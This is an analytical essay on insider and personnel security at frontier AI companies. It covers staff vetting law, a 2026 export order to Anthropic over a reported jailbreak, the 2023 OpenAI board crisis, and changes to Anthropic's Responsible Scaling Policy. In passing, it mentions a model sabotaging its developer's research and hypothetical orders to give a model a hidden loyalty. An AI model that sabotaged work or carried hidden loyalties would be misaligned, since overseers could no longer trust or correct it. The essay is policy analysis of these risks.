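Most of the barred steps would add little to the company's security, except perhaps the medical and drug tests that nuclear plants rely on. The company could lawfully go much further than typical commercial checks do. It could employ its own counterintelligence analysts, interview the engineer's former colleagues, ask for reports of foreign travel and repeat all its checks every year.

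Delays and difficulty recruiting are probably bigger obstacles than cost. An engineer with offers from three AI companies may not wait months for one to finish its interviews, or may resent having to report holidays abroad. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel security can slow research and deter the best candidates. A company that drops a lawful check for these reasons does so because of competitive pressure rather than employment law.

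Outsiders know little about how each company screens and monitors its staff. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their checks for high-risk jobs and report any cases of staff ignoring security rules, whether or not they meant harm. They add that even excellent personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch.

On 29 April 2026 Grassley and Senator Jim Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. Each letter contained the same nine questions, which appear in Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators asked how each company vets and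 monitors people with privileged access, how many people can reach the weights, and whether the company believes it can protect the weights from China. They also asked whether it would tell the government about a theft, and what help it wanted from Congress.

In two questions about nationality, the senators asked how many Chinese citizens each company employs, how many of them can access the weights, and which jobs are closed to them. A company that said it closed jobs to all Chinese citizens might be admitting to unlawful discrimination, unless a federal rule or contract required the restriction. Even counting Chinese employees is awkward. Employers record some details of foreign workers' status on the form that proves their right to work, but federal law forbids employers to use that form for most other purposes.

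The senators asked for replies by 26 May, although Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave the date as 20 May. None of the nine companies appears to have published its answers. They may have replied in private, since publishing a detailed account of their defences could help spies.

### Whether Congress should relax the rules

The letters cited a report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people abroad as a matter of policy. If that is true, a company has a reason to warn and protect its ethnic Chinese employees, but it may also be tempted to avoid hiring ethnic Chinese people. The federal government has made a similar mistake. In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with 59 offences, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets,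 and the judge apologised to him. The laboratory's former head of counterintelligence said Lee's ethnicity had been a major reason for suspecting him.

Exclusion would also deprive the companies of many of their best people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 came from abroad or had studied abroad. It also reports that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Those who feel unwelcome can take their knowledge elsewhere. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. He left for China five years later and led the development of its missiles.

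These laws also protect employees who criticise their company. Executives who could investigate staff in secret might look hardest at the people who complain about safety, and a confidential finding of "foreign influence" would be hard to challenge. The right to see a report lets an innocent person correct a case of mistaken identity or a neighbour's malicious story, which could otherwise end a career in a small industry.

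The main argument for an exemption is that it would need to cover few people. Just Security argues that Congress could override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar state laws for defined sensitive AI jobs without changing anyone else's rights. Those might be jobs that let people copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards. Lyons would go much further, with counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient, and authority for companies, particularly in technology, to check their employees for foreign influence. He also stressed that any law should target the Chinese party-state and not Chinese people, whom he described as often the first victims of its coercion. He called America's ability to attract foreign talent a decisive advantage.

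The narrow version seems easier to justify, especially if Congress copied the safeguards in the exception for federal agencies. An official outside the company would have to approve each decision to withhold a report, and the engineer would eventually receive a version without the sensitive parts. Executives then could not use the exemption on their own against an employee they disliked.

Even so, the exemption would only let the company keep its assessment secret, without improving it. No change to California's employment law would give a company access to intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that companies may need the government's help.

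## The June 2026 export order to Anthropic and the offer of federal vetting

An AI company that barred foreign staff from a model on its own initiative would risk breaking discrimination law. It also lacks access to intelligence files that might help it identify people who pose a security risk. In June 2026 the federal government acted on both problems within about a week. A presidential memorandum offered AI companies help with vetting, and then the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign person, including its own employees, access to its two most advanced models.

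### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before sending Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 abroad or giving any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

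Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It also cut off its own foreign staff. The company protested that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls on Fable 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, though Commerce kept the right to reimpose them. In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use of the two models (Baran, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). None of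 the commitments Baran reports concern staff vetting.

### How giving an employee access becomes an export

The order could reach Anthropic's own offices because of the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Under this rule, an engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled source code to a colleague from India on a work visa has exported it to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of a foreign person excludes citizens and lawful residents, so green-card holders are treated like citizens.

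Commerce normally publishes lists of what it controls. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

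Lawyers also doubted that the order was legal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A customer who types a question into Fable never receives its code or weights. One customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

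The government's case was stronger for insiders. Harvard Law Review notes that giving someone the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. The legal doubts therefore matter less for the few foreign employees who handle weights than for colleagues who only query an internal model.

A wilful violation of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, more than the maximum for economic espionage. While the order was in force, an engineer who knowingly gave a foreign colleague access to Mythos 5 might have committed a serious crime by doing what would have been ordinary teamwork the day before the order.

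Anthropic could have applied for licences to bring its foreign employees back. Just Security describes the usual process, in which each application covers one person and includes a résumé that officials check for signs that the technology might reach someone who shouldn't have it. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the licence is granted. For some technology, nationals of partner countries don't need a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exemption.

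The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress in July that these departments did not have to approve the order itself. A licence application for one engineer would therefore have received a wider review than the order that shut out all of Anthropic's foreign staff.

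### Technology control plans

Aerospace firms, chip makers and universities have employed foreign engineers under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. Commerce's guidance lists six parts of a plan, and the table shows how an AI company might adapt them.

| Part of the plan | Possible version at an AI company |
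|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named executive is responsible for the plan and can refuse access |
| Physical security | Closed rooms or buildings for work on weights and unreleased models |
| Information security | Separate permissions for weights, code and internal models; logs of files opened, questions asked and answers given |
| Personnel screening | Checks that become deeper as access becomes more dangerous |
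| Training | Staff learn which tests could produce controlled information and whom they may show it to |
| Self-evaluation | Regular audits of the permissions and logs |

Companies already do some of this for their own reasons. Meta keeps other staff out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation.

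The logs would need the most adaptation. An aerospace firm keeps its secrets in drawings and documents, so a record of who opened which file shows roughly what each person learned. An AI model can produce information that nobody has stored. Suppose an engineer is testing whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon. An ordinary log would record only that the engineer had used the model, although one of its answers might be controlled information. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees ask and what the model answers. The company would then have to restrict access to the logs too, since they would contain any controlled answers.

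Such logs would be useful well beyond export control, because an employee using a model to hunt for software flaws to sell would ask it similar questions regardless of nationality.

Arms export rules are stricter than the Commerce Department's, and the government's policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A company often cannot know in advance which rules a model's answer will fall under. Just Security expects companies would have to keep some employees off tests designed to draw out weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work.

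A company writes its own control plan and can usually change it. But the government can make the plan's safeguards a condition of an employee's licence, and an executive who then dropped them would break export law. Few of the private controls described so far bind a company's leaders this way.

### Whom the order missed

Within hours, the order changed who could use a model inside a private company, and Anthropic's executives could not overrule it. Kessler told Congress that other developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the government's voluntary reviews of new models.

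But the order sorted people by immigration status. A Canadian on a work visa with a clean record lost access, while an American secretly working for a foreign government would have kept it. A citizen could break the order by giving a foreign person access, but merely misusing the model would not have broken it. Linwei Ding, who stole Google's AI secrets, was a permanent resident, so an order like this one would not have covered him.

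It would apparently also have missed an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that he was charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The Washington Post's *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade. A check of his immigration status would therefore have cleared him. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, but they allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which his wife and son left the country that month, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If the allegations are true, questions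 about foreign contacts might have revealed something, depending on when the contacts began.

Officials were worried about what people could do with the models after getting round the safeguards, and they did not design the order as an insider control. It applied to foreign employees because the deemed-export rule covers them. The order covered only two models, so the same employees could apparently keep working with Anthropic's other models. It also covered only one company, so Anthropic's rivals could keep their foreign researchers working on their best models. The vetting rules for nuclear plants, by contrast, bind every operator.

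Sending an order privately to one company also invites suspicion about the government's motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers wondered whether the government was targeting it. Kessler said his bureau had acted on its evaluation of the risks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

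### The offer of help with vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly, but one paragraph deals with protecting the companies that make it. That paragraph gives the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, running joint exercises, making data centres more secure and "assisting with personnel vetting".

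Any company can therefore decline, and the agencies can build a partnership that leaves out vetting. The memorandum also depends on funding from Congress and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. It does not specify what the assistance would consist of. A company that already employs former intelligence officers would benefit modestly from advice on what to ask job applicants, and much more from a search of government files for an applicant's name.

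Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would ease the problem with California's law on background reports, which can entitle a candidate to see what an outside investigator found. But an employee could then lose access to important work for reasons that neither the employee nor the company could examine. The company might also face discrimination claims, because the national security exceptions in discrimination law probably would not apply to a recommendation it is free to ignore.

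The 120 days ran out on 3 October. It is unclear whether any company has received help with vetting. Neither the agencies nor the companies seem to have announced any, though they would have good reasons to keep it quiet. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA took a key role in a voluntary programme for testing AI models, but that programme does not vet the people who work on them. In July, Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) noted that the White House had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it had ordered for quantum research.

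AI companies have meanwhile been hiring their own experts. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its staff. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there. A former CIA officer can teach a company how to investigate such applicants but cannot give it access to the agency's files.

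### Barring, vetting or recruiting foreign staff

Before the June export order, some officials had floated going much further by barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that the president issued on 2 June.

A serious argument for a bar is that vetting works worst on people whose bank accounts, former employers and families are in a country that will not help American investigators. A flat rule needs no investigators, and a skilled liar cannot talk around it. But it would not cover citizens or green-card holders, and it would shut out many honest people.

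The companies would also lose researchers they depend on. Just Security cites an estimate that 72 per cent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. China is trying to win them back through recruitment programmes such as Qiming, and its offers would be more attractive if the United States barred them.

Dwoskin and colleagues report that Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, has called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wants a faster route to citizenship for them. This would solve the companies' problem with export law, because the deemed-export rule does not apply to permanent residents or citizens. It would do little about espionage beyond the background checks that naturalisation already involves, because an engineer with family in Shanghai is just as open to pressure after becoming a citizen.

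Just Security proposes matching the checks to what each person could do. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or hacking skills, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation, with a review of their finances and continuous checks afterwards.

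This proposal fits the danger better than a ban or faster citizenship, but it is mainly about foreign employees. An American who can copy the weights could do just as much harm. Giving everyone in the same job the same checks would address that risk and also make the company safer under discrimination law. The most thorough checks would still have the weaknesses of government vetting.

Just Security also calls on the government to publish a framework for vetting foreign staff with sensitive access, so that companies do not have to guess the rules from letters sent to their competitors. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

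## OpenAI in November 2023: staff equity and the reversal of a board decision

The export order could bind Anthropic's executives because it came from outside the company. Inside a company, usually only the board of directors can remove the chief executive, who may be the company's most powerful insider. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night, nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman was returning as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that seemed to depend on Altman.

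Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Several participants testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents that became public.

### The board's power and its stated reason

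OpenAI was a charity that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Delaware law generally leaves a board free to hire and fire executives (JD Supra). OpenAI's bylaws also let directors remove one another at any time, with or without cause (AIPressRoom). Investors could not vote the directors out (Fortune, 2023), and even Microsoft, which invested about $13 billion in all, had no seat on the board.

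On the six-member board, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley formed a majority against Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with him. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", which he sent as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he did not check her claims with the other people involved.

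The board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified in 2026 that there was "no single cause" but a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to the board's oversight. She and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

### Friday to Tuesday

GeekWire reconstructs the crisis from more than 200 court documents. The board told Murati on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon on Friday that he was being removed. By Friday night, Brockman had resigned, as had Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

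On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft put the cost of hiring the whole team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles.

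On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" (Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They called the board "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, according to passages quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. Murati and Sutskever were among the signatories.

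On Tuesday Altman discussed possible new directors by text message with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott responded to one candidate with "Strong strong no". That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Taylor later testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. The board therefore kept its legal power throughout and used it to reverse its own decision.

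Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and gave Altman much more leverage (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there would not have had to start from nothing. Nadella said he had wanted to stop them from scattering to competitors.

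In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had hired to investigate, concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

### What an employee stood to lose

Start-ups commonly pay staff partly in equity, so employees gain if the company grows. Shares or options often vest in instalments over four years, and people who leave normally lose only the unvested part. OpenAI instead granted "profit participation units", which gave the holder a claim on future profits, but staff earned and sold them in much the same way.

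A private company's shares have no public market, so an employee can hold shares worth millions and still lack the cash to buy a house. A tender offer lets staff sell shares to investors at a fixed price during a limited period. The company usually decides who may take part and how much each may sell.

When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for OpenAI's units that valued the company at about $86 billion. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the buyers planned to purchase up to $1 billion worth, and possibly more, from employees and other investors. If employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in doubt.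 The investors had not yet sent the money, and Fortune judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back.

Suppose an engineer joined in November 2021 with 4,000 units that vest evenly over four years. At the tender price each unit is worth $1,000, so the whole grant is worth $4 million. Half the units have vested, and the engineer has arranged to sell 1,000 of them for $1 million. These figures are invented, but the two company valuations in the table are real, including the roughly $29 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI earlier in 2023. The table assumes that a unit's price moves in proportion to the company's value.

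| Outcome | Cash now | Value of remaining equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the sale goes ahead | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| The sale fails but OpenAI keeps its value | None | $4 million | $4 million |
| The sale fails and OpenAI's value falls back to $29 billion | None | $1.35 million | $1.35 million |
| OpenAI collapses and Microsoft replaces only the unvested units | None | $2 million in Microsoft shares | $2 million |
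| OpenAI collapses and nobody compensates the engineer | None | None | None |

A failed sale alone would not have made the engineer poorer on paper, although missing out on $1 million in cash might have hurt. The greater danger was that colleagues would leave and the units would become worthless. Once most of the staff had threatened to go, supporting the board was probably the worst financial choice. Signing the letter required little commitment, because signatories wrote only that they "may choose to" resign. If the threat worked, they would keep their jobs, their equity and the sale.

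Some employees had far more at stake than this engineer. SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, estimated that key employees' units were going to be worth more than $10 million each.

### Whether money explains the letter

The employees' financial interest is consistent with the timing and near-unanimity of the revolt. But equity gives employees a stake in their company's value, and a reason to support its leader only if that value seems to depend on the leader. If the investors had been willing to go ahead under Shear, the same equity would have given staff a reason to calm down and keep working.

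Several people also acted against their apparent financial interest. Pachocki and the others who resigned on Friday risked losing their unvested units, and had no public offer from Microsoft yet. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman although he held equity. Asked whether he had worried that weekend about losing it, he said he "was not concerned". His vote is better evidence than his testimony, because when he testified he still had a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which gave him reasons not to describe the staff or himself as greedy.

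Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Employees worried about the share sale could also have sent such messages, but they at least show that the revolt started before Microsoft had promised everyone a job.

The board's silence probably did a lot of damage. The directors had given employees one vague sentence of explanation, while Altman had made their company famous and their units valuable. Staff had not read the memo, and Murati, who had supplied its evidence, publicly sided with Altman. Nadella, who could not get a clear explanation either, called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected staff to "feel strongly either way".

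Others signed because they believed in OpenAI's mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury she had feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. According to an account on SarkariForms, she understood that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Campbell testified for Musk, so she had no obvious reason to make the signatories look good.

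The directors saw the mission differently. Executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and Sutskever recalled Toner replying that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati complained in text messages that the board did not "care if everyone quits". The board's apparent willingness to let the company collapse gave employees a reason to sign the staff letter, whether they had joined to build safe AI or were worried about their finances.

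Peer pressure must have helped too. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that about 500 people had signed at the outset and more than 700 by Monday afternoon, while colleagues posted the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Anyone who held out would soon have been conspicuous. In December 2023, Business Insider reported that long-serving employees had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. Those employees tended to have the most equity, so their financial stake may have influenced whether many others signed.

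Nobody seems to have surveyed the signatories in a way that would separate these motives. The 97 per cent who signed included both recent recruits with little vested equity and people with fortunes at stake, which suggests that the size of a holding made little difference. Most likely, loyalty and confusion started the revolt, and the share sale and Microsoft's offer made it easy for nearly everyone to join. A board that wants to remove a chief executive in similar circumstances would first have to explain itself to the staff and secure their equity.

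### The exit agreements

Equity could also keep people quiet after they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or later criticised the company, could lose even their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, leaving them with units they could not sell.

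Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He had lost only his unvested units by resigning, but keeping his freedom to criticise OpenAI put his vested units at risk too.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

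The threat may have worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out, since a former employee would have had to risk a fortune to test it. It also protected the company's leaders from criticism by the people best placed to describe how those leaders handled safety and security. OpenAI's board had presumably never chosen to give executives this protection, and press coverage ended it faster than a lawsuit could have.

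### Share sales and listings by late 2026

The tender offer closed in early 2024 at the planned $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). In October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. By May 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and expected it to list on the stock market later that year. Anthropic has also filed for a listing.

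If the engineer in the example had sold 1,000 units in the tender, the remaining 3,000 would have been worth close to $30 million by May 2026, less any dilution from new shares OpenAI had issued since. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified at the trial, confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

This growth has changed employees' incentives in two opposite ways. Those who have already sold millions of dollars of stock can afford to resign on principle or accept a board decision that lowers the price of their remaining shares. Those who have not yet sold have much more to lose from a scandal than they did in 2023, especially in the months before a listing.

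Once a company is listed, its staff can choose when to sell their shares, subject to insider-trading rules and an initial lock-up period, often about six months. A leader could no longer keep staff from selling by delaying a tender offer or excluding critics from it. However, if investors disliked a chief executive's dismissal, the share price would fall within minutes, and every employee could calculate their own loss.

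Dismissing Altman has also become harder. Since October 2025, it has required votes from two-thirds of the non-employee directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. With nine eligible directors, for example, a dismissal would take six votes instead of five. Fan and Nguyen, in a law journal article on the affair, propose requiring AI start-ups to set up a board committee on security and safety. This might give directors better evidence than second-hand screenshots, but they would still have to keep the staff from leaving.

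### Soldiers and officials

President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander of United Nations forces in Korea, in April 1951. MacArthur came home to parades and Truman's popularity suffered, but the decision stood. MacArthur's officers could not threaten to leave for a rival army, and their pay depended on rank and length of service, not on whether he kept his command.

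It can also be a federal crime for an official to take part in a government matter that affects their own finances. At OpenAI, people who stood to gain or lose millions of dollars openly and legally pressed the board to reverse its decision. Federal civilian employees may resign but may not strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981.

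A soldier must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and following orders is no defence to an obvious crime. A private employee has no comparable professional duty, only everyone's duty to obey the law, though California courts protect employees fired for refusing to commit a crime. None of this would have helped OpenAI's board, because Altman had not told anyone to do anything unlawful. Such a duty would matter more if a chief executive ordered engineers to sabotage a safety test or give a model a hidden loyalty, but even then the order might not clearly break any law.

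Soldiers and officials face some of the same pressures. A soldier's promotion depends on reports by superiors, and an official may hope for a well-paid job with a contractor. People in uniform also feel loyalty and peer pressure, perhaps more strongly than engineers do. But state employees do not also have a personal fortune at stake, and a leader's followers cannot move together to another employer.

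### Employees who opposed their companies

Equity has not stopped everyone from speaking out. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly called for a right to warn about the dangers of AI. Campbell testified that after OpenAI closed its two long-term safety teams, about half of her team left rather than take other jobs at the company.

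In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, said much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won, according to Fortune (2025). This is strong evidence that some people will act against their financial interests. But Markov, like most of the critics, spoke after leaving, when the company could no longer fire him and had given up its threat to cancel vested equity.

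More than 1,100 current employees of AI companies also spoke out in July 2026 by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Many of them presumably held equity that a slowdown could make less valuable.

The signatories wanted a measure that would also apply to rival companies, so none was asking an employer to fall behind alone. They also did not have to choose between their chief executive and their board. The letter shows that many staff will publicly support restraint across the industry, but it is weaker evidence that they would back directors who dismissed a successful leader just before a share sale.

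## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a security commitment its author can revise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, including security against some of its own staff, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that its security had to stop, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise to keep risks acceptably low whatever other companies did.

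### What the policy is and who may change it

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out the risks the company tests for and the safeguards and security it will apply. The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says it always intended to keep updating it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect most of the board. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of the differences, by the day it takes effect. It does not have to give advance notice, so outsiders may have no chance to object.

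Until 2026 the policy worked through AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. When a model crossed a threshold, such as the ability to seriously help someone trying to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply the next level's standards. Each level had one standard for preventing misuse by customers and another for preventing theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

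| Version | In force from | Security against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | At ASL-3, attackers without a state behind them should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | ASL-3 covers insiders, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 no longer covers any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state |
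| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better; a standard covering every insider is only a recommendation to the industry |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The same as 3.0 |

### The May 2025 change

Before version 2.2, the only insiders that the policy explicitly excluded from the threats ASL-3 security had to cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 also excluded an employee whom a foreign government had pressured into copying the weights, even if the attempt was clumsy, and a skilled insider who stole them with no outside backing. Anthropic's change log (2026) describes this amendment as a minor revision to a footnote.

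Eight days later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had.

Anthropic considered separately the two dangers that could trigger ASL-3. The first was that a model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that harm to come from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and thought a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. The second danger was a model able to do a junior AI researcher's job. There, Anthropic worried mainly that the model itself would sabotage the company's work, which would not require a theft.

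The argument about weapons leaves out how much damage one thief could do. An employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic could never take it back, whereas it can often fix a jailbreak. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, accused Anthropic of weakening its security requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He pointed out that the new wording excluded people with access to systems that process the weights, and guessed that they might be a large share of the staff.

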